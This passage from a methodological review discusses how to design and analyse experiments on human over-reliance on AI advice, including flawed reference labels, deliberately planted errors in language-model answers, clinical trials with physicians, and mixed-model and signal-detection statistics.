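A model that learns from flawed labels can learn their flaws. Suppose that the repository lists an arthritic knee as healthy, and that the model, trained on similar mistakes, also calls it healthy. If the panel is right about this knee, the repository label reverses the score for both possible answers:

| Student's answer | By the repository label (healthy) | By the panel's grade (arthritis) |
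|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" (follows the AI) | correct adherence | over-reliance |
| "Arthritis" (rejects the AI) | under-reliance | corrective override |

A student who notices the bone spurs and overrules the AI loses a point, while a student who copies the AI gains one. If many items are like this, the experiment will overstate the AI's benefit and hide over-reliance.

The knee experiment had only two items of this kind, and students followed the AI in 51 of the 102 judgements on them. Three other X-rays were labelled healthy in the repository, but both the AI and the panel classed them as arthritic. Under the panel's grades, 101 judgements on these X-rays changed from over-reliance to correct adherence. Baltay and colleagues say that their data do not support a shared bias between the classifier and the labels. The classifier agreed with the repository on 61% of the X-rays where the panel's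 grade differed from the repository's, and on 82% of the others. Because the researchers determined the classifier's errors when they chose the X-rays, the experiment can't show how often a model and its labels make the same mistakes in ordinary use.

*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately mislabelled up to a quarter of the training data. The models still appeared accurate when the data used to check them contained the same systematic mistakes.

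*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example that shows how large the distortion can be. A reference test detects 50% of patients who have the disease and a new test detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 80% of the patients whom the reference test found, so its measured sensitivity is right. Now suppose that their results on diseased patients have a correlation of 0.4. The share of these patients whom both tests detect is:

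0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.48

The new test then appears to detect 0.48/0.50 = 96% of cases. It still misses one case in five, but the reference test misses most of those too.

An experiment on AI advice compares aided with unaided readers, and errors in the labels can affect the two unequally. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often biased the difference between two tests only slightly. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not. AI advice can create that situation because it draws aided readers towards the model's mistakes, while unaided readers make their own.

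Errors shared by the model and the reference answers are hard to correct for afterwards. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several statistical corrections, and all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. It is better to get reference answers from a source that had no part in training the model.

An independent reference can still be wrong or measure something different. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses checking ordinary X-rays against a three-dimensional dental scan, which is independent of the X-ray but detects only 89–91% of the disease found in tissue. The review also accepts labels that experts assign from the same image, as long as researchers claim only that a reader or model matches the experts' reading of it. The knee panel is a reference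 of this kind, so its grades show how well the students read X-rays, but not whether they identified the patients who had the disease.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel members often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for the five grades and 0.38 for the choice between arthritis and no arthritis. However, 84% of ratings were within one grade of each other. X-rays with identical sets of ratings sometimes got different final grades after discussion.

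The panel also gave higher grades than the repository on average (1.43 against 1.22), so it may have been stricter rather than more accurate. It changed five knees from healthy to arthritic and none the other way, but that could be chance (p = .063). Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the results depended on which of two expert standards was used, which is the most their evidence supports.

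The experiment has other weaknesses. A quarter of the students dropped out, and the researchers did not register their plan in advance. They convened the panel after a preliminary analysis showed that the labels conflicted with the AI's predictions and the students' answers. By the panel's grades, accuracy was lower in the second session despite the washout (p = .008), and AI still had no significant benefit after adjusting for this (p = .101). The analysis treated the students, but not the X-rays, as a sample from a larger population, so even the strong result with the repository labels generalizes only to other students reading these 50 knees.

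The choice of labels also affected a secondary result. More extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the repository labels, and this association held after correction for testing several traits. It disappeared, and its direction reversed, when students were scored against the panel's grades. Baltay and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about personality from either result.

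### What to do with indeterminate cases

The panel put almost half of the X-rays in grade 1, and Baltay and colleagues scored the experiment in three ways to deal with them. The accuracy of the AI and the rate of over-reliance below follow from their published counts:

| Reference answers | X-rays | AI accuracy | Odds ratio for AI help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 70% | 1.23 (p = .002) | 52% |
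| Panel, grade 1 excluded | 27 | 78% | 1.16 (p = .178) | 35% |
| Panel, grade 1 as healthy | 50 | 70% | 1.02 (p = .841) | 46% |
| Panel, grade 1 as arthritis | 50 | 60% | 1.11 (p = .271) | 52% |

The students gave the same answers in every row. The kind of error they accepted also depends on how the doubtful knees are handled. If those knees are excluded, every case of over-reliance is an accepted miss, because the AI gave no false alarms on the six healthy knees. If they count as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases are false alarms. If they count as arthritic, all 533 cases are misses. A researcher who reported only one row could draw a firm but baseless conclusion about which mistakes students tend to accept.

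Excluding disputed cases is the simplest approach, and it keeps experimenters from marking a reasonable answer as wrong. But it removes the cases on which people may most want advice, so the results apply only to clear ones. In the knee experiment, it also reduced the number of wrong AI answers from 15 to six.

Assigning all doubtful cases first to one class and then to the other keeps every case in the analysis, but the benefit could lie outside the range of the two results. The AI classified nine of the doubtful knees as arthritic and 14 as healthy, so under either assignment it is right about some and wrong about others, and its good and bad effects partly cancel. The repository labels, which mix the two classes, gave a larger benefit than either assignment. To find the full range, an analyst would have to give each doubtful knee the label that makes the AI look most helpful, and then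 the label that makes it look least helpful.

The third treatment is to score answers against a probability. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes measures that compare a model's output with the spread of expert opinion instead of a majority label, and the same idea works for people's answers. Suppose that six out of ten radiologists see arthritis in an X-ray. The answer "arthritis" then earns 0.6 of a point and "healthy" earns 0.4. If AI advice moves ten students from "healthy" to "arthritis", the total score changes by:

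10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points

With the majority label, the same ten changes would add 10 points, and with the opposite label they would subtract 10. If the radiologists were evenly split, the changes would not affect the score, which seems fair. Over-reliance is counted the same way, so a student who follows the advice "arthritis" on this X-ray adds 0.4 of a case to the over-reliance count. The best possible score is now below 100%, so researchers should report it next to the students' scores.

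Estimating probabilities from experts' votes takes more experts than most studies have. A panel of three can produce only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and with agreement as low as in the knee study, another three experts might produce quite different ones. Grade 1 also records doubt without giving a probability, so three experts who all choose it have not put the chance of arthritis at 50%. Even a large panel measures how experts would read the image, not the patient's chance of having the disease.

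With about ten experts per image, a probability is likely the best choice. With only three, it seems better to exclude the indeterminate cases from the main analysis and report the full range of results with them included. The experimenter should decide how to handle these cases before seeing any participant's answers, because in the knee data that decision could have produced either a clear benefit or none.

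## Planting errors in the answers of language models

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave a label such as "pneumonia", which was either right or wrong. A language model writes a paragraph, which might name the right disease but recommend the wrong test. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such partly correct answers complicate the usual ways of measuring over-reliance. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis but orders a different test has followed the AI on one claim but not the other. Experimenters therefore have to score each claim separately, or choose in advance one claim that determines whether the participant's final answer is right.

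The wording of an answer can also affect whether readers notice an error. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond strongly to stated confidence. If a model writes more hesitantly when it is wrong, readers can use the hesitation as a warning. An experimenter who inserts an error into a confident answer removes that warning. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same wrong claim in either hesitant or confident wording.

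Language models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked seven models for the ten most likely diagnoses for each of 158 patient records, and repeated each request five times. They measured the overlap between a model's lists by dividing the number of shared diagnoses by the total number of distinct diagnoses in the lists. Two lists of ten with three diagnoses in common would score 3/17, or 0.18. ChatGPT-4o, the least consistent model, scored 0.15. If participants chat with such a model themselves, two people with the same case may get quite different advice.

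### Frozen, edited and live answers

Experimenters can save one answer per item and show it to everyone, edit the saved answer, or let participants talk to the model:

| Method | Control over errors | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The experimenter knows the errors in advance but can't assign them at random | Real errors, but no follow-up questions |
| Edited | The experimenter chooses the errors and can assign them at random | The errors may not resemble real ones |
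| Live | Errors occur unpredictably, and experts have to find them afterwards | Closest to ordinary use |

It is particularly hard to tell whether the AI caused a mistake in a live conversation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) partly solved this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, while a separate AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor saw the suggestions in a random selection of consultations. In the others, the system produced them without showing them to the doctor.

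When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and 38.8% with hidden ones (adjusted figures). Because doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, only the 17-point difference could be due to over-reliance. That difference was not significant (p = .09), so the experiment is only weak evidence that the suggestions misled the doctors. Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% with hidden ones.

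Even with the hidden suggestions, the comparison isn't completely fair. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so its suggestions depended on what the doctor asked, and doctors who could see the suggestions may have asked different questions. The assistant may therefore have made errors in different consultations in the two conditions, even though the researchers randomised the cases.

An experimenter can also show every participant the same first answer and then let them ask the live model questions. The model may correct a planted error when asked about it, so the experimenter has to record whether the error had been corrected before each participant decided.

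### How to plant an error

Edited answers allow the most control, but a careless edit can make the error too easy or impossible to find. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Take an answer that experts have confirmed is correct.
2. Change one decisive claim, so that anyone who accepts it will reach the wrong conclusion.
3. Rewrite the reasoning and conclusion to agree with the changed claim.
4. Match the length, tone and stated confidence of the correct version.
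5. Ask experts who did not write the error to confirm that the claim is wrong and that participants could realistically discover this.

Suppose that participants have to decide whether someone in London can reach an office in Tokyo by phoning at 9:30 a.m. in January. The office closes at 6 p.m. The two versions of the AI's answer could be:

| Part | Correct version | Version with the error |
|---|---|---|
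| Decisive claim | In January, Tokyo is nine hours ahead of London. | In January, Tokyo is eight hours ahead of London. |
| Reasoning | It will be 6:30 p.m. in Tokyo. | It will be 5:30 p.m. in Tokyo. |
| Conclusion | The office will already be closed. | The office will still be open. |

The error is plausible because the difference is eight hours in summer, when British clocks go forward. If the experimenter had changed only the conclusion, the answer would have described an office that closes at 6 p.m. as open at 6:30. Participants could have spotted that contradiction without knowing anything about time zones, so the item would have tested how carefully they read.

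The expert check has two parts because an error can be real but undetectable. If participants have no way to find out the time difference, following the advice may be the best decision they can make. Researchers can test this in a small pilot by telling people that the answer contains an error and asking them to find it. If hardly anyone finds it, missing it in the main study isn't evidence of carelessness, while an error that everyone finds immediately may be too easy.

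In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, researchers gave GPT-4 a medical textbook and had it draft fictional cases with correct and deliberately wrong recommendations. They compared the diagnoses with the textbook, and a physician then checked that each case was plausible and that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. These checks confirm that the errors were real, but a pilot study would give better evidence of how hard they were to notice.

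Researchers should edit the correct answers in the same way as the wrong ones, for example by having the same person lightly rephrase both. Otherwise participants may notice that some answers sound less like a machine and distrust them.

### Physicians who received deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences'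 *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to marked the answers:

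| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in top diagnoses on the altered cases was twice as large:

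2 × (90.5 − 76.1) = 28.8 points

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

The trial shows convincingly that physicians diagnose worse with wrong advice than with right advice. The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But the trial had no group without AI, and the comparison group got correct advice on the same cases. Suppose that physicians working alone would get 75% of the altered cases right, and that right advice raises this to 90% while wrong advice lowers it to 62%. Then 15 points of the 28-point gap would come from help that one group didn't receive, and only 13 from the harm done by the errors. Even if every physician spotted and ignored the errors, a 15-point gap would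 remain.

A third group without AI would separate the two effects, and a two-step workflow could also help.

### When the format changes the answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used frozen answers to compare ways of presenting a diagnosis. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer, with all its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a "chain of thought").

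They prompted GPT-4 separately for each format, so its diagnoses differed between formats as well as its wording:

| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (p = .150) |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (p = .446) |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points (p = .001) |

The radiologists gained most from the format in which the model was most often right and least from the one in which it was most often wrong. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, about 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the argument, which no longer had a significant advantage.

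The researchers object that this leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference. It does, but in many of those cases one group received a right diagnosis and another a wrong one. After a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step argument than with the single diagnosis (p = .016). The experiment is good evidence that radiologists did better with this particular set of arguments, but weak evidence that step-by-step explanations were the reason.

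The results for wrong advice have the same problem. Radiologists with the list gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 63% of assessments when its explanation was correct and in 80% when it was not. In the other two groups, the figures were between 25% and 31%. But the list had seven wrong main diagnoses and the argument only four, so at least some of the wrong diagnoses came from different cases. The wrong answers of the group without AI could serve as a baseline, much as the hidden suggestions did in the Spanish experiment.

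The experimenter could run a cleaner test by editing the answers so that the same wrong diagnosis appears as a bare statement, at the top of a list and at the end of an argument, and doing the same with the right diagnosis. The experimenter would also need to account for length, because the single diagnoses averaged 63 words and the other formats about 200.

### Misled or merely not helped

In the second part of their study, Yu and colleagues showed 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital frozen answers from ChatGPT-o1. The physicians ranged from those who had just finished their residency to consultant haematologists. They diagnosed each of five patients with rare blood diseases three times, first from the admission record, then after seeing the model's ten suggestions, and finally after reading its reasoning.

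The model's output improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but did not significantly benefit specialists. When the right diagnosis was missing from the output, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that such output may mislead clinicians.

This conclusion depends on separating two outcomes that their main classification combines. They counted a case as improved if the right diagnosis appeared in the physician's second or third answer, and otherwise as "unchanged or declined". A physician who starts with the wrong diagnosis and gets no useful suggestion will normally stay wrong, so staying wrong doesn't show that the model misled them. Only a physician who starts with the right diagnosis and abandons it has clearly been misled. Few physicians may start with the right diagnosis of a rare disease, especially among the less experienced, so an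 experiment meant to measure harm should include cases that participants usually get right without help.

The physicians also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have made them more resistant to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred particularly strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it first. Because the reasoning always came after the list, any further improvement could have come from thinking about the case longer.

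### Errors on easy and difficult tasks

A model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than failures on hard ones. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers had planted errors in one, three or five of the diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex. Each diagram appeared with a sketch of what it should look like, and participants later saw a summary of the tool's results, so they didn't need expertise to recognise a failure.

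Participants could then use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions. They earned 50 cents for each success but had to bid for each attempt. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the attempt is worth to them. If the tool succeeds 70% of the time, an attempt is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents.

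| Errors in ten examples | Value at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, and both steps were significant (p = .009 and p = .028). But bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, and people who had seen an almost perfect tool bid far less than it seemed to be worth. This suggests under-reliance, although participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions or allowed for the effort involved.

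People bid about the same amount whether they had seen errors on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) or on complex ones (25 cents; p = .161). The researchers had treated 5 cents as the smallest difference that would matter, and their estimate is precise enough to make an average effect of that size unlikely. In a questionnaire, however, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did (p = .036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

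Because participants knew which diagrams had failed, the experiment measured how they reacted to errors, not whether they could find them. Errors in simple answers may be easier to notice, so difficulty could still matter when participants have to check the answers themselves.

### Whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones

Programmers are good subjects for studying this question because they routinely review code written by language models. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and also collected bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. They trained a second model to write critiques of the code, mainly using the inserted bugs. On ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

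This suggests that what a model learns from inserted bugs is useful for natural ones, but it doesn't show that people find the two equally easy to detect. The sample of natural bugs also left out any that nobody had noticed, which are probably the most dangerous.

The medical experiments don't settle the question either, because each used only one kind of error. Comparing results across them would be unwise, because even among the radiologists, who saw only natural errors, the share of wrong diagnoses they followed ranged from 25% to 80%.

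Planted errors could be easier to find than a model's own errors if the edit leaves awkward wording or contradicts a detail elsewhere in the answer. They could also be harder to find, because an editor can keep everything else that makes the answer look good, while a model that has misunderstood a case may make several errors at once.

Because language models are inconsistent, an experimenter can compare planted errors directly with natural ones. She can ask a model the same question many times and keep the questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Each of these questions then has a right answer and a naturally wrong one. She makes a third version by planting an error in the right answer, and randomly assigns participants to one of the three. Since all three versions answer the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. To compare how easily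 people detect the two kinds of error, she should plant an error that leads to the same wrong conclusion as the natural one. This method leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, on which its mistakes may be more convincing.

Whether an error is natural also matters when another AI checks the answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. They also told half of the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and showed them an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval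 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit may be smaller with natural errors. ChatGPT didn't make the planted errors itself, so there is no particular reason to expect other models to make them. But models share some natural weaknesses. All seven that Yu and colleagues tested did badly on the same four blood diseases. If ChatGPT misses one of these diseases, three other models might miss it too and turn the light green.

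### What participants look up

People can check a paragraph of advice against a textbook, a search engine or another chatbot. Whether the experiment allows this can change the result completely. Suppose that 40% of participants would look up a claim if they could, that looking it up always reveals the error, and that 60% of those who don't check accept it. Over-reliance is then:

checking forbidden: 60%

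checking allowed: 0.6 × 60% = 36%

Both figures can be correct. The first measures how well people judge the text using only what they know, and the second also includes their decision to check. The doctors in the Spanish experiment could not use outside sources in either condition, so Cusacovich and colleagues warn that their unassisted condition doesn't represent usual care. The Pakistani physicians could use conventional diagnostic resources, which is closer to normal practice, but they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. A different time limit might have changed how many of them checked.

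Participants in online experiments may check answers against outside sources, even when the researchers didn't intend it. The diagram researchers blocked pasting into their website to discourage the use of automated tools, but this can't stop someone from consulting a phone. Spitzer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised their quiz cases and found no sign of it, but a participant who searches for a published case may still find the solution.

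A practical compromise is to provide a small reference library inside the experiment and record which pages each participant opens. Participants must be able to detect the planted error using the library. In the London example, a page on British summer time would be enough. The experimenter can then separate participants who never checked from those who read the right page and still accepted the error. The experimenter should also ask at the end whether anyone used other sources. People who choose to check may also be better at the task, so comparing them with those who don't check doesn't isolate the effect of checking. To measure that effect, the experimenter has to give the library to a random half of participants.

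### Whether the results apply to newer models

By the time researchers publish an experiment with a language model, users have often moved on to a newer one. The first physician trial used ChatGPT-4o, and the second, less than a year later, used ChatGPT-5.1. The two trials can't show whether physicians are more or less easily misled by the newer model, because every physician in the second trial saw errors and the researchers compared only those who were warned with those who weren't.

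How people respond to a particular text doesn't depend on which model wrote it, unless they know the model's name or reputation. A physician misled by a paragraph in 2025 could be misled by the same paragraph from a later model. What may change is how often the model writes such a paragraph. In the first trial, the assumptions used above imply that physicians got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases with right advice and 61.7% with wrong advice. If a newer model were wrong in 5% of cases and physicians treated its advice in the same way, their accuracy would be:

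0.95 × 90.5% + 0.05 × 61.7% = 89.1%

The loss compared with perfect advice would then be 1.4 points, a tenth of the loss in the trial. But if the model is rarely wrong, physicians may stop checking its advice, and their accuracy when it is wrong could fall below 61.7%. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise if the newer model fails mainly on cases that specialists also get wrong. Planted errors that any trained doctor should notice would then be a poor substitute for the model's real errors.

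An experimenter can test this by keeping a set of edited answers and showing it to new participants under the new model's name. If the new participants follow the wrong advice more often than earlier ones did, the cause may be the model's reputation or a general change in attitudes to AI. Randomly labelling the same answers with the old or the new name would distinguish these explanations. The experimenter also needs a sample of the new model's own answers to see what mistakes it makes.

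## Sample size and statistical analysis of repeated decisions

If 200 people each judge 20 X-rays, the experimenter gets 4,000 answers. These answers are not independent, because answers from the same person or about the same X-ray tend to be alike.

Suppose that differences between people explain 10% of the variation in whether they follow the advice, and differences between X-rays explain another 10%. If we set the total variance to 1, the variance of the average rate is:

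0.1/200 + 0.1/20 + 0.8/4,000 = 0.0057

The average of n independent answers has a variance of 1/n, so a variance of 0.0057 means these 4,000 answers are only as informative as about 175 independent ones. Most of the loss comes from having only 20 X-rays.

Treating repeated decisions as independent makes results look more certain than they are. In the knee X-ray experiment, Baltay and colleagues used an exact McNemar test to compare the 61 diagnoses that students changed from wrong to right after seeing the AI's prediction with the 40 they changed from right to wrong, judged by the panel's grades (p = .046). The test treats the 101 changes as independent, but they came from 51 students and 27 X-rays. If several students changed their answer on one X-ray for the same reason, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

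A simple remedy is to average each person's answers before comparing groups. Baer and colleagues turned 4,000 predictions about curves into 200 scores, one per participant, and compared the groups with t-tests. Averaging accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but the result could still depend on the particular curves used as items.

### A model that uses every answer

A logistic mixed model keeps all the answers and accounts for both people and items. It predicts the log-odds of following the advice, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of following it. For a study with two blocks, one with an explanation and one without, the model is:

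log-odds = b0 + b1 × explanation + b2 × AI right + b3 × explanation × AI right + b4 × period + person + item

Explanation is 1 when the participant sees an explanation and 0 otherwise. AI right is 1 when the advice is right, and period is 1 in the second block.

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| b0 | How often do people follow wrong advice in the first block without an explanation? |
| b1 | Does the explanation change how often they follow wrong advice? |
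| b2 | Without an explanation, do they follow right advice more than wrong advice? |
| b3 | Does the explanation widen or narrow that difference? |
| b4 | Do people follow advice more or less in the second block? |
| person | How much do people differ in their readiness to follow advice? |
| item | How much do items differ in how often people follow the advice on them? |

The last two terms are random effects, which treat the participants and items as samples, like the readers and cases in a medical study. If an X-ray comes with correct advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, each version needs its own item effect, because people are more likely to follow correct advice and to reject wrong advice when the X-ray is easy.

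The interaction, b3, distinguishes an explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad from one that merely makes them agree more. Suppose that people respond to a heatmap and a written explanation as follows, with an AI that is right on 75% of items:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Heatmap | 83% | 46% | 75.8% |
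| Written explanation | 90% | 67% | 75.8% |

Both explanations raise accuracy equally. If we ignore differences between people and items, b3 is 0.36 for the heatmap and 0.10 for the written explanation. The heatmap slightly lowers over-reliance (b1 = −0.16), while the written explanation raises it a good deal (b1 = 0.71).

These interpretations apply only if the outcome is whether people followed the advice. If the outcome is whether they answered correctly, b3 becomes 0.04 for the heatmap and 1.52 for the written explanation, because agreeing with the AI more often improves accuracy when the AI is right and reduces it when the AI is wrong. A researcher who confused the two outcomes would choose the wrong type of explanation.

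Mishra and colleagues used accuracy as the main outcome of their used-car experiment and also modelled agreement. In the agreement model, the interaction between explanations and AI correctness was about 0.14, with a standard error of 0.165 (p ≈ .4), so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. The data do not show that explanations improved discrimination, but they can't rule out an improvement as large as the invented heatmap's.

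### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes the same data with two numbers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by calling the rate of following right advice the hit rate (H) and the rate of following wrong advice the false-alarm rate (F). The two measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

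The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people separate right from wrong advice better. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Heatmap | 1.05 | −0.43 |
| Written explanation | 0.84 | −0.86 |

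The heatmap raises sensitivity and leaves bias almost unchanged, while the written explanation only shifts bias. The used-car experiment resembles the written-explanation case. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.31 in the group that saw only the overall verdict and 0.38 in the group with the full display, while bias (c) was −0.31 and −0.56, respectively.

The choice of scale can affect the conclusion. The written explanation narrows the gap between right and wrong advice from 30 to 23 percentage points, which looks like worse discrimination. But discrimination improves slightly on the log-odds scale and stays the same by d′. If the mixed model uses the normal curve instead of log-odds (a probit model), b3 is the change in d′, so the two analyses agree.

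The values of d′ and c also depend on which trials a study counts. Berger and colleagues count only those in which the person first disagreed with the AI. Across their ten datasets, people adopted right advice in 34% of these trials and wrong advice in 20%, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. The researchers conclude that people are too reluctant to take advice. In the four datasets that included explanations, they found no clear overall pattern in either measure. A one-step study that counts all trials will usually give a lower c, because it includes trials in which the person would have agreed with the AI anyway.

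Calculating d′ for each participant is risky when there are few wrong items. If someone follows all the wrong advice, F is 100% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. But suppose that a participant follows the advice on all 16 items, 12 right and 4 wrong:

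H = 12.5/13 = 96%, F = 4.5/5 = 90%, d′ = 1.77 − 1.28 = 0.49

This person never distinguished right from wrong advice, but has a higher d′ than either used-car group. The error comes from correcting 12 items and 4 items by the same amount. A mixed model avoids this error by estimating everyone's responses together.

What d′ and c measure also depends on what counts as a hit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present, with or without different kinds of AI help, and d′ and c were the main outcomes. If a hit there means reporting a theme that is present, d′ measures how well people find themes rather than how well they judge advice.

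### How the number of wrong items limits precision

If everyone sees the same four wrong answers, the over-reliance rate rests on four items however many people take part. Suppose that 45% of people follow wrong advice on average, and that this share varies between wrong items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the mean over items is then:

4 wrong items: 20/√4 = 10 points

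16 wrong items: 20/√16 = 5 points

The 95% intervals differ even more, because experimenters also have to estimate the spread from those few items. The interval is about ±32 points with four items and ±11 with 16.

Recruiting more people barely helps. If we include the chance variation in individual answers but ignore differences between participants, the standard errors in percentage points are:

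| Participants | 4 wrong items | 16 wrong items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Fifty people who see 16 wrong answers give a better estimate than 1,000 people who see four. Comparing two explanations on the same wrong items is more precise, because an item that fools everyone raises both rates. Differences between items then add error only if the explanation's effect varies from item to item. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across items, it contributes a standard error of 5 points with four items and 2.5 with 16.

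Each participant need not see every wrong item. Mishra and colleagues showed each person four wrong recommendations drawn from a pool of 16. The larger pool was useful because the listings varied in difficulty much more than the people varied in skill. If people judge an average listing correctly 65% of the time, the estimated spread implies 82% for a listing one standard deviation easier and 42% for one that much harder. Participants' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, about what chance alone would produce when each person judges 16 listings.

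Even 16 listings with wrong advice were too few for one comparison. Participants overrode wrong advice in 46.5% of cases when the AI's verdicts from the photographs and the technical data conflicted, and in 31.2% when they agreed. Each figure comes from 480 answers but only eight listings. The researchers' comparison of listings implies a standard error of about 8 points for the difference (p = .086). Treating the answers as independent would reduce the standard error to 3.1 points and make the evidence look very strong.

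Repeating the study with the same listings could reproduce a result that depends on those listings. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new but comparable items, and often more of them.

### Forty images and 36 degrees of freedom

A published analysis of the face-detection experiment with rising or falling accuracy had the same limit. Pesenti and colleagues had 359 people judge 40 images each, giving 14,360 judgements before exclusions. The analysis tested whether people corrected boxes less accurately when the image was difficult or when the classifier had misplaced the box. These tests had only 36 degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information left for estimating random variation. That number is the 40 images minus the four groups they fell into (easy or difficult, with a correct or misplaced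 box), so even ten times as many participants would not have changed it.

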